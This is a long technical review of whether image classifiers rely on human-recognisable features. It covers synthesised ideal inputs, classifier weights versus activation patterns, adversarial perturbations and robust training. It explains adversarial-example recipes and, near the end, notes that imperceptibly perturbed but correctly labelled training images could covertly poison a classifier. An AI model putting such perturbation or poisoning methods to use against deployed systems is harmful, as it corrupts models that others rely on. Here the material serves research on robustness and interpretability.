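# Do Image Classifiers Use the Features People Use? The Evidence from Weights and Synthesised Ideal Inputs

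## The question and the ideas it needs

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "race car". Programmers give it a large collection of labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. Nobody writes rules for what a cat looks like. On standard benchmarks these programs now match or beat human accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show how a classifier arrives at its labels. It may recognise cats by the ears, whiskers and fur that a person would use, or by something else that often appears with cats in photographs.

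One way to investigate is to have a computer search for the picture that gets the highest possible cat score from a classifier that labels cats correctly. The result may not look like a cat. damiensnyder, in *damiensnyder's shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, remembered such pictures as "mutant cats with three faces and five eyes". This is only a recollection, but experiments on other classes have produced stranger results. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took a network trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection and made pictures that it assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, although people could not recognise most of them. Cats and dogs were among the hardest classes to fake with their main method. The researchers suggested that the network had more cat and dog photographs to learn from, or that it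 split its confidence among so many similar breeds that no single breed got all of it.

### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In the example from Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025), a greyscale picture 50 pixels wide and 50 high becomes 2,500 numbers, which define one point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Cat pictures fill a complicated region of that space, and training is a search for that region's boundary.

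The classifier is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of small ones called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs, called activations, become the next layer's inputs.

However deep the network, its last step is simple. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, define the representation of a picture $x$, written $R(x)$, as the activations of the last layer before the output. The network then computes a class score for each class $c$ by adding up those activations, each multiplied by a weight:

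$$S_c(x) = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,R_i(x)$$

A deep classifier applies a linear classifier, meaning a weighted sum, to a representation that the earlier layers have learned. Suppose the representation of some photograph is just two numbers, 2 and 1. With no bias, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give the class "cat" a score of 3.5, and weights of 1 and −0.5 give "dog" a score of 1.5.

The network finally converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If cat and dog are the only classes, scores of 3.5 and 1.5 give a cat probability of about 88%. Raising the cat score by one point would lift that to about 95%, and so would lowering the dog score by one point. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were among the first to compute pictures of what a large classifier had learned about each class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they searched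 for a high class score instead of a high probability, because a search for high probability can succeed by making the picture less like the other classes.

### Why ears have no special standing

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. That number could be how furry a picture is, the value of one entry of the representation, or the strength of a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels that no person would notice.

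The definition matters because of how training treats features. Take a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for everything else. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as it can, and the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. Multiply this out, and each feature contributes only $-w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, its weight times its average agreement with the label. If the presence of ears has an agreement of 0.6 and a faint texture also has 0.6, one could swap the two and the loss would stay the same. Nothing in the expression depends on whether a person can see the feature or has a word for it. Ears are, in their words, "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

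Real losses are more complicated, and a network's architecture makes some features easier to learn than others, so training may favour ears over texture or texture over ears. But that bias comes from the designer's choices. Rewarding accuracy does not in itself favour the features people use.

### Changing the picture instead of the weights

During training, a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that helps. The list of those rates of change is the gradient. The same calculation works with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to move, a procedure known as gradient ascent on the input. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the step for any activation inside the network. For a class score it reads

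$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial S_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The search starts from a picture $x_0$, often random noise. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and the step size $\eta$ controls the amount. The search stops when the score passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. The result is an ideal input for the class, but only in a local sense, since a different starting picture might have led to a higher score. Most methods also add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result similar to natural pictures.

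A photograph of a bird on a branch may activate a neuron strongly without showing whether the neuron responded to the bird or the branch. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits synthesis with separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. This is true for the synthesised image, because whatever the search added did raise the neuron's activation. It does not follow that the same thing raised the activation on ordinary photographs, where it may rarely occur.

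The starting picture makes a great difference. From noise, a search without a prior usually ends in a high-frequency pattern that looks like nothing. From a photograph of a school bus, it can end in a picture that still looks like the same bus but that the network labels "ostrich". The small change that does this is an adversarial perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an earlier one-step recipe for making one:

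$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and biases, $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the true label. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever makes the loss larger. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large effect when they all raise the loss. A stronger version takes many smaller steps and returns the picture to the permitted range after each one.

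Adversarial training uses such perturbations as a defence. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues replace that aim with

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each training picture, an inner search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\varepsilon$ that most increases the network's error, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A network trained this way is a robust classifier, and one trained without the inner search is a standard classifier. In these early experiments, the training gave only partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the best network labelled 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack.

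Adversarial training also removes the benefit of learning non-robust features, which predict the class on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if people do not notice the permitted perturbations, the network will learn to ignore some of the same things people ignore, and will be more likely to use similar features. Robust classifiers are therefore an obvious place to look for the features people use.

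### Present, used, and used by people

The claim that a network "has learned about ears" could mean several things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that the feature is present in the representation. A researcher can test this by checking whether the activations differ between pictures with ears and pictures without. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this coactivation. A common method is to fit a small linear classifier to the activations and test whether it can separate the two sets. The choice of pictures can spoil the test. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, a detector for "basketball" may only be detecting orange.

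A network can represent a feature without using it for a given class. For example, it might represent ears because they help tell other animals apart, but give that information a weight of zero for the class "cat". To show that the output depends on a feature, one has to remove or alter the feature and see whether the score changes. Freiesleben makes this functional role his second requirement, and the results he reviews show why. Researchers had matched single neurons or groups of neurons to concepts such as "airplane" by coactivation. When they removed such units, performance on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He takes this as evidence that single units don't stand for concepts. It is weaker evidence about the network as a whole, which could spread the same information over many units.

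Researchers can also alter the picture. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements in their synthesised pictures, and the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it. They note that psychologists also remove parts of pictures to learn which ones matter for human recognition.

Showing that people use a feature requires that last kind of experiment. Measurements on a network cannot show this, and asking people is not enough, because someone may name the ears but actually go by the outline of the head. From here on, "human feature" means a feature that experiments have shown to affect how people categorise.

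Comparing the decisions of people and networks gives a more indirect test. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) synthesised pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to set a given classifier against another, that classifier predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not meaningless to people. However, these pictures were designed to make the classifiers being tested disagree. On pictures made to split other pairs of models, the same classifiers did better than chance, though still worse than people did at predicting one another. A result like this shows that people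 and classifiers categorise some pictures differently, but it does not identify the feature responsible.

### Overlap and faithfulness

The subject raises two questions. The first is about overlap, or whether the features a classifier uses match the ones people use. The second is about faithfulness, or whether the pictures and other explanations researchers produce of a classifier's features correctly show what its output depends on. Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other, so looking at a synthesised cat isn't enough to answer both.

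In work by Engstrom and colleagues, the answer to both questions is plausibly yes. They searched for pictures that maximised single entries of a robust classifier's representation. The resulting pictures contained easily recognisable things, and the same entry gave the same kind of thing from different starting pictures. The same concepts also appeared in the real test photographs that activated that entry most, which is some evidence that they were not artefacts of the search. The evidence for a match with human features is weaker, since it rests on the pictures being recognisable and not on an experiment with people.

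An accurate picture of what a classifier uses can also show something people don't recognise. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training pictures so that a standard classifier would assign each to some other class, then gave each picture that wrong label. To a person, every picture looked mislabelled. A new network trained on them still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the perturbations must have contained features that predict the real classes but that people couldn't recognise. Some perturbations involve no such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes these as "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

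Conversely, a network can have fairly human features even when its ideal inputs suggest otherwise. Ideal inputs for "bell pepper" often show scattered bits of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. Perhaps the network learned only the skin. But the survey by Nguyen and colleagues allows for another explanation, that adding fragments is easier than assembling a whole object when the search moves one pixel at a time. If so, the network may respond to whole peppers, and the scattered fragments come from the search.

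A synthesised image is most likely to mislead when the network uses the wrong features and the image hides them. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) warn in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that when an image prior is too strong, the search maximises the prior and can conceal how the network fails. Some classifiers, for example, have told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. With a strong enough prior, the search could produce a realistic wolf for such a network, and viewers would wrongly conclude that the network recognises wolves by the animal's own features.

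Ilyas and colleagues go further, arguing that any prior added to improve readability hides features that matter to a standard classifier. In their view, an explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network only if training has already given the network suitable features. How much a prior hides in practice should be tested separately for each method.

Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, so the features they use likely overlap to some extent with the ones people use. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could rely on their overall shape, on cues people also use such as shoelaces, on a typical knitted texture that people ignore, or on accidental features of the dataset such as the background. He finds evidence for several of these. Parts of a trained network often transfer well to new tasks, which would be hard to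 explain if the network had learned only accidental features, while adversarial perturbations suggest that networks also rely on things people disregard. He speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do.

It is less clear what such a mismatch would mean. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that people fail to use some of these features only because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in a pattern spread across a whole image. It also raises the question of whether people would use these features if they could. If they would, a classifier that relies on a faint knitted texture may differ from people mainly in what it can detect rather than in what it counts as a sweater.

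## What a large weight does and does not show

A class score is a weighted sum of features, but the features with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that mark the class. Neuroscientists have often trained a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from recordings at many points in the brain, then treated the points with the largest weights as the places where the states differ. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that such a classifier can give a large weight to a point that has nothing to do with the mental state and a small weight to a point that reflects it. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

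### A feature that cancels noise

Imagine a classifier that has to tell pale moths from dark ones. Every photograph shows a moth on the same grey wall, but the light changes from one photograph to the next. The classifier receives two features, the brightness of the moth ($x_1$) and the brightness of the wall ($x_2$), each measured as a difference from its average:

$$x_1 = y + d + e_1, \qquad x_2 = d + e_2$$

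Here $y$ is +1 for a pale moth and −1 for a dark one, and the two are equally common. The light $d$ falls on both the moth and the wall, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are camera noise. All three are normally distributed with mean zero, with variance 1 for $d$ and 0.1 for each of $e_1$ and $e_2$.

The average pale moth lies at $\mu = (1, 0)$ and the average dark moth at $(-1, 0)$. The wall is equally bright on average in both classes, so a classifier that had only $x_2$ would be right half the time. With only $x_1$ it would be right about 83% of the time, with errors arising because a dark moth in strong light can look as bright as a pale moth in weak light. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ solves most of this problem because it cancels the light, leaving $x_1 - x_2 = y + e_1 - e_2$.

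The best linear classifier does almost exactly that. When two normally distributed classes differ only in their means, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, up to scale. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a class, which has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and their covariance off it:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu \propto (1.1,\ -1)$$

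This classifier is correct about 99% of the time. Its weight for the wall is 91% as large as its weight for the moth, although the wall's brightness alone carries no information about the class.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues describe the weights as a filter that amplifies the signal and suppresses everything else, so a single weight mixes the two effects. In one of their examples, a feature with a correlation of 0.04 with the class gets twice the weight of a feature with a correlation of 0.83, and the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. The sign of a weight can also mislead. The negative weight on the wall does not mean that pale moths tend to sit on dark walls.

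This can happen in many ways in photographs. *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark for methods that explain image classifiers, gives the example of background pixels that reveal the lighting, which a classifier can use to correct the brightness of the object. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of weather and objects that partly hide the thing to recognise. People also judge how pale a surface is partly by comparing it with its surroundings, so a classifier with a large weight on the wall could be classifying moths much as people do.

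The 2026 paper also points out that the same weights can mean something quite different in other data. If the light never changed and the two brightnesses varied independently, weights of (1.1, −1) would mean that a dark wall really was evidence for a pale moth. The weights alone do not show which case applies.

By the usual test, which is to alter a feature alone, the moth classifier does use the wall. If someone edits the photograph to brighten just the wall by one unit, the score falls by 1. But if the light gets stronger by one unit, both brightnesses rise by one and the score rises by only 0.1. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar case without the noise, where the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and they take it as a reason to question the claim that a model "uses" a feature.

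### From weights to an activation pattern

A researcher may instead want to know which features vary along with the classifier's output. In their earlier work, Haufe and colleagues give a conversion for this. For a single output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, it is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x\, w = \mathrm{Cov}[x, \hat{s}]$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. They call $a$ the activation pattern. In the moth example, the class itself adds 1 to the variance of $x_1$, and the conversion gives

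$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.31 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The wall no longer appears in the pattern, which points along the class mean. If the features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix only rescales each weight, so one can interpret the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues say that features in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated too.

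An activation pattern can have a nonzero entry for a feature that the classifier ignores, so it is not a corrected version of the weights. A worse classifier that uses only the moth, with weights (1, 0), has the activation pattern (2.1, 1), because moth and wall both get brighter in strong light. The wall's entry is almost half the moth's, although repainting the wall would not change the score. A pattern entry shows how the feature and the score vary together in ordinary data, whereas a weight shows the effect on the score of changing that feature alone.

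For a classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which anyone could compute from the labelled data alone. The pattern shows which features vary with the class, but it is a poor guide to how this particular classifier detects the class.

### One classifier, two ideal inputs

The weights and the pattern can both turn up as the answer to a search for an ideal input. The moth classifier's score for "pale" is $w^\top x$, which can grow forever, so the search needs some constraint on $x$. The simplest is to limit its length to $r$. A weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the ideal input is

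$$x^* = r\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert} = r\,(0.74,\ -0.67)$$

Another option is to limit how unusual the input is compared with the data:

$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x \le r^2$$

The quantity on the left is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as long if the data rarely vary in that direction. Making moth and wall brighter together is cheap, because changes in the light do that all the time. Making one brighter and the other darker is expensive. At the highest score within this limit, the gradient of the score must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, so $w$ must be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}x$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma$ gives

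$$x^* \propto \Sigma w \propto \Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \mu = (1, 0)$$

Using the covariance of all the data instead of the covariance within a class gives the same direction. The ideal input is then the activation pattern.

For the same classifier, the length limit produces a pale moth on an unusually dark wall, and the covariance limit produces a pale moth on an ordinary wall. Both answers are correct. Someone who saw only the dark wall might conclude that the classifier had learned something false about where pale moths rest. The image with the ordinary wall gives a good picture of the class but doesn't show that the classifier responds to the wall. The image priors that researchers add to such searches work partly like the covariance limit, since they also penalise inputs that are unusual for the data.

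The gap between the two inputs' scores also depends on the constraint. At length 1, the input along the weights scores 1.49 and the class mean scores 1.10. At the Mahalanobis distance of the class mean, the class mean scores highest, but an input along the weights would score 1.08, only slightly less. A search with the covariance limit that stopped early could therefore return something between the two.

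### What robust training does to the weights

The moth example is a small case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed to explain adversarial perturbations. Their model has two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The classifier assigns each input $x$ to a class by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. An adversary may move each input but is penalised by the Euclidean length of the move, which differs from the Mahalanobis distance that the classifier uses.

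Their first theorem puts a number on the damage. Let $C$ be the price the adversary pays for larger perturbations and $n$ the number of features. The adversary then raises the loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - n$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. The moth data are far from that. Their variance is 2.1 in the direction where moth and wall brighten together, and 0.1 in the direction where one brightens and the other darkens. With $C = 20$, a value chosen only for illustration, the extra loss is about 3.05, and nearly all of it comes from the direction with variance 0.1. If the same total variance were spread evenly, the extra loss would be about 0.20. The classifier is very sensitive to the difference between moth and wall because that difference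 is so reliable, and the adversary can exploit this with a short step.

The second theorem describes what adversarial training learns. They proved it for small perturbations and a slightly relaxed version of the problem. Training still finds the true mean, but in place of $\Sigma$ it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

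The term $1/\lambda$ grows as the adversary is allowed larger perturbations. When it is zero, $\Sigma_r$ equals $\Sigma$ and the result is the ordinary classifier. When it is very large, $\Sigma_r$ is almost a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, so the weights point in almost the same direction as the class mean.

Setting $1/\lambda = 1$ shows the effect on the moths, though this value too is illustrative and does not correspond to a particular perturbation limit. The variances rise from 2.1 and 0.1 to about 3.84 and 1.37. The weights, scaled to length 1, change from (0.74, −0.67) to about (0.90, −0.43), and their angle to the class mean falls from 42° to 25°.

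The robust weights are right on about 94% of ordinary photographs, compared with about 99% for the standard weights. Whether they do better against an adversary depends on how far the adversary can move each input. At a distance of 0.7, the robust weights are right about 64% of the time and the standard weights 55%. At a distance of 0.5, the standard weights are still very slightly more accurate.

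A third theorem concerns the gradient of the score, which for a linear classifier is just the weights. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training aligns the gradient more closely with the line joining the two class means, in the worst case over all possible directions of that line. With the moths' covariance, the worst-case angle between the two falls from about 65° to 28°. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement in every case. If the means had differed only along a direction in which the light acts, the standard weights would already have been aligned with that line.

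In this model, a search limited only by length, without any image prior, finds an input nearer the class mean when the classifier is robust. That may be part of why robust networks produce more recognisable pictures. However, the class mean is a property of the data, and moving towards it doesn't necessarily make a classifier more human. The robust moth classifier corrects for the light less well than the standard one, so if people judge the moth against the wall, the standard classifier is arguably closer to them.

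The example is also an incomplete model of real non-robust features. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ combines a useful feature with one that is useless alone. Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features in a way that allows such combinations, but they argue that the classifiers in their dataset experiments could not have generalised if the perturbations had contained only such combinations.

### How much this matters in practice

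A suppressor gets a large weight only if it shares a lot of noise with a useful feature. If the variance of the light were 0.01 instead of 1, the best weights would be proportional to (0.11, −0.01), and the wall's weight would mislead hardly anyone. So we need to know how often real data look like the moth example.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested this with recordings from electrodes inside the skull of one patient with epilepsy. The patient was resting, so the recordings contained realistic noise but no experimental signal. The researchers invented two conditions, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one of them, and trained classifiers to tell the conditions apart. They therefore knew which channels distinguished the conditions. They varied the strength of the signal and the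 number of channels that carried it.

Channels without a signal received misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked among the top ten. For support vector machines, a common type of classifier, the cosine similarity between the weights and the true signal averaged 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 across whole channels, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the safe alternative, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

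These results are good evidence that weights can be informative. As the researchers admit, the results are harder to apply to a new problem, because one usually doesn't know how strong or widespread the signal is. The researchers also did not vary how strongly the channels' noise was correlated. In the moth example, the ratio of the best weights depends on that correlation and would not change if the signal were stronger. Signal strength probably made such a difference to the brain classifiers because they had about 38,000 features and only 116 trials, and their training penalised large weights.

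The outcome was much worse in a test built around suppressors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A strong distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers and applied more than a dozen explanation methods to them.

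Most methods gave substantial importance to the upper right corner, even when the classifier was almost perfect. These included the plain weights and gradients, as well as LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, three widely used ways of scoring the parts of an input. Some methods rated that corner above the lower left, where there was signal and no distractor. The activation pattern and PatternNet, which extends it to neural networks, recovered both signal areas best. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also found, by calculation, that several methods assign non-zero importance to a suppressor when features are correlated.

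Whether these methods failed depends on what an explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class. By that standard, marking the upper right corner as important is an error. But the classifiers' scores did depend on that corner, so a method that highlighted it was faithful to the classifier. The best methods' explanations of single images closely matched their explanations of the whole dataset and barely resembled the images themselves, which suggests that they mostly reflected the training data rather than the classifier. The researchers also say it is hard to estimate how large the problem is in real applications.

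### Weights inside a deep network

Deep networks add the simpler difficulty of scale. Recording the wall's brightness in units ten times smaller would make every value of $x_2$ ten times larger and shrink its best weight from −1 to −0.1, but the classifier would give the same answers. Similarly, in a network with the common activation function that sets negative values to zero, doubling a neuron's activation and halving the weights that follow it changes no output. The size of a weight therefore means little unless we also know how much the activation it multiplies usually varies.

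Correlation can also make weights misleading. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) studied concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "band-aid". Researchers usually get such a vector from the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept. In a two-dimensional simulation, rotating the unrelated noise rotated these weights, although the concept's direction had not changed. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is the activation pattern for this task, still pointed in the concept's direction.

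Pahde and colleagues then tested real networks on images where they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, which let them measure the concept's true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern was closer than the weights to the true direction, but the weights separated the images better. They therefore recommend using the weights to detect a concept and the pattern to measure how strongly a network responds to it.

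Much the same is true of single neurons. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, estimated the part of the input that each neuron in VGG-16 detects, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. Estimates based on the weights removed some of the information in the first layer but did hardly better than random directions in the higher layers. Estimates based on patterns learned from data did much better. This suggests that much of the effect of the weights in a deep network is to cancel parts of the input other than the one the neuron detects.

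The simple linear pattern also did poorly when Kindermans and colleagues used each method to rank patches of a photograph and blanked out the highest-ranked patches first. A version with separate patterns for a neuron's active and inactive states lowered the network's confidence fastest by a large margin. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a method for non-linear classifiers in general, which approximates the classifier near one input with a linear model and converts that model's weights into a pattern. On the *XAI-TRIS* images, this method assigned less importance to irrelevant features than other methods.

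There is also evidence that the distinction can disappear. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compares both kinds of concept vector for 148 concepts in the network ResNet50 and calls their average similarity surprisingly high. The two vectors were almost identical with 10 training examples but differed with 50. This is probably because a few examples are not enough to show which features share noise, so the classifier has little noise to cancel and its vector ends up close to the difference between the averages.

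In the last layer, weights and patterns can coincide for another reason. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes networks that continue training after they label every training picture correctly. The representations of pictures in each class converge to their mean, leaving no noise within the class to cancel. The weights for that class come to point in the direction from the average of all classes to the class mean. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for this, including classes of equal size and consistent labels. The result applies to the last layer's features, which may still depend on the pixels through a great deal of cancelling.

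Even when weights and patterns agree, both may reflect something other than the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect a concept such as "horse", collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses, and trained a second classifier with those mistakes as its positive examples. Across all the concepts, classifiers trained on mistakes reached 74% accuracy, against 81% for those trained normally. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the weight-based vectors and from 80% to 54% for the pattern-based ones, where guessing would give 50%. Converting weights into a pattern can remove a feature that only cancels noise, but it keeps everything that tends to accompany the concept, such as the grass behind a horse.

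## Experiments that separate human cues from other predictive cues

In ordinary photographs a horse's outline, its coat and the grass behind it usually appear together, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a classifier used. To separate the cues, researchers have made pictures in which they conflict or one is missing. In the best-known of these experiments, researchers added a perturbation too faint for a person to notice that conflicts with everything the person can see in the picture.

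### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues start with definitions for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that a change of units cannot make a feature look more important. A feature $f$ is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if its average agreement with the label is at least $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

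It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if the agreement survives the worst perturbation an adversary may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and inf stands for the lowest value the adversary can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but a permitted perturbation can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label.

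Two linear features show the difference. Each measures how far a picture lies along some direction in pixel space, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the data in that direction, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can lower the agreement by at most $\varepsilon/s$. Suppose both features have a usefulness of 0.4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the pictures vary a lot in the first direction, with $s = 5$, the adversary can reduce the agreement only to 0.3. If they vary little in the second, with $s = 0.5$, the agreement can fall to −0.6, which means the feature points to the wrong class.

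Neither definition mentions people. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the permitted perturbations, which researchers choose so that people hardly notice them. A robust feature can still be one that nobody uses, such as the average colour of the background.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raises a more basic objection. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that returns the same values on all real pictures but very different values on slightly altered ones. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features. He concludes that we can't learn anything about the data from the definition unless we also specify which functions a classifier could plausibly learn. The experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they use features that real networks did learn.

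### Pictures with the wrong labels

For the relabelling experiment mentioned earlier, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers, on CIFAR-10. For each training picture $x$ they picked a target class $t$ and searched nearby for a picture that the network would assign to it:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L_C(x', t)$$

Here $L_C$ is the trained network's loss. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, would change each number by less than 1% of its range. They labelled each perturbed picture $t$, trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

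They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each picture got a random class. In the other, every picture got the class after its own in the list, so that all birds became "cats" and all deer became "dogs". They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine groups of animals. The new networks labelled these shares of ordinary test pictures correctly:

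| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The lower scores in the last row are more surprising. What a person sees in the training pictures is almost useless for predicting random targets, but it predicts fixed targets perfectly. A network that used it to learn to call birds cats would also call an ordinary bird a cat. The new network gave the true class for 43.7% of ordinary test pictures and the shifted class for only 16.2%, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations, even though it could have learned from the visible content.

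As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust classifier instead, so the perturbations should have contained little information about the target. This time the new network gave the shifted class for 65.5% of pictures and the true class for 5.8%, as expected if it had learned from the visible content.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a replication of the main result on CIFAR-10, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, and got 55% and 44%. The networks are therefore unlikely to have learned only quirks of the original test set.

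Nakkiran points out that the result also implies an attack on training data. Someone could leave every label correct but perturb each picture towards the next class. Since the names of the classes are arbitrary, the trained network should then give answers shifted by one class about 43.7% of the time. A person checking the data would see only correctly labelled pictures.

### Other explanations for the result

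When the target labels are random, some of the accuracy may come from robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. That is too little to turn a cat into a dog. But random labels start out uncorrelated with the feature, so moving every picture slightly towards its new label creates a weak correlation that a network could learn from.

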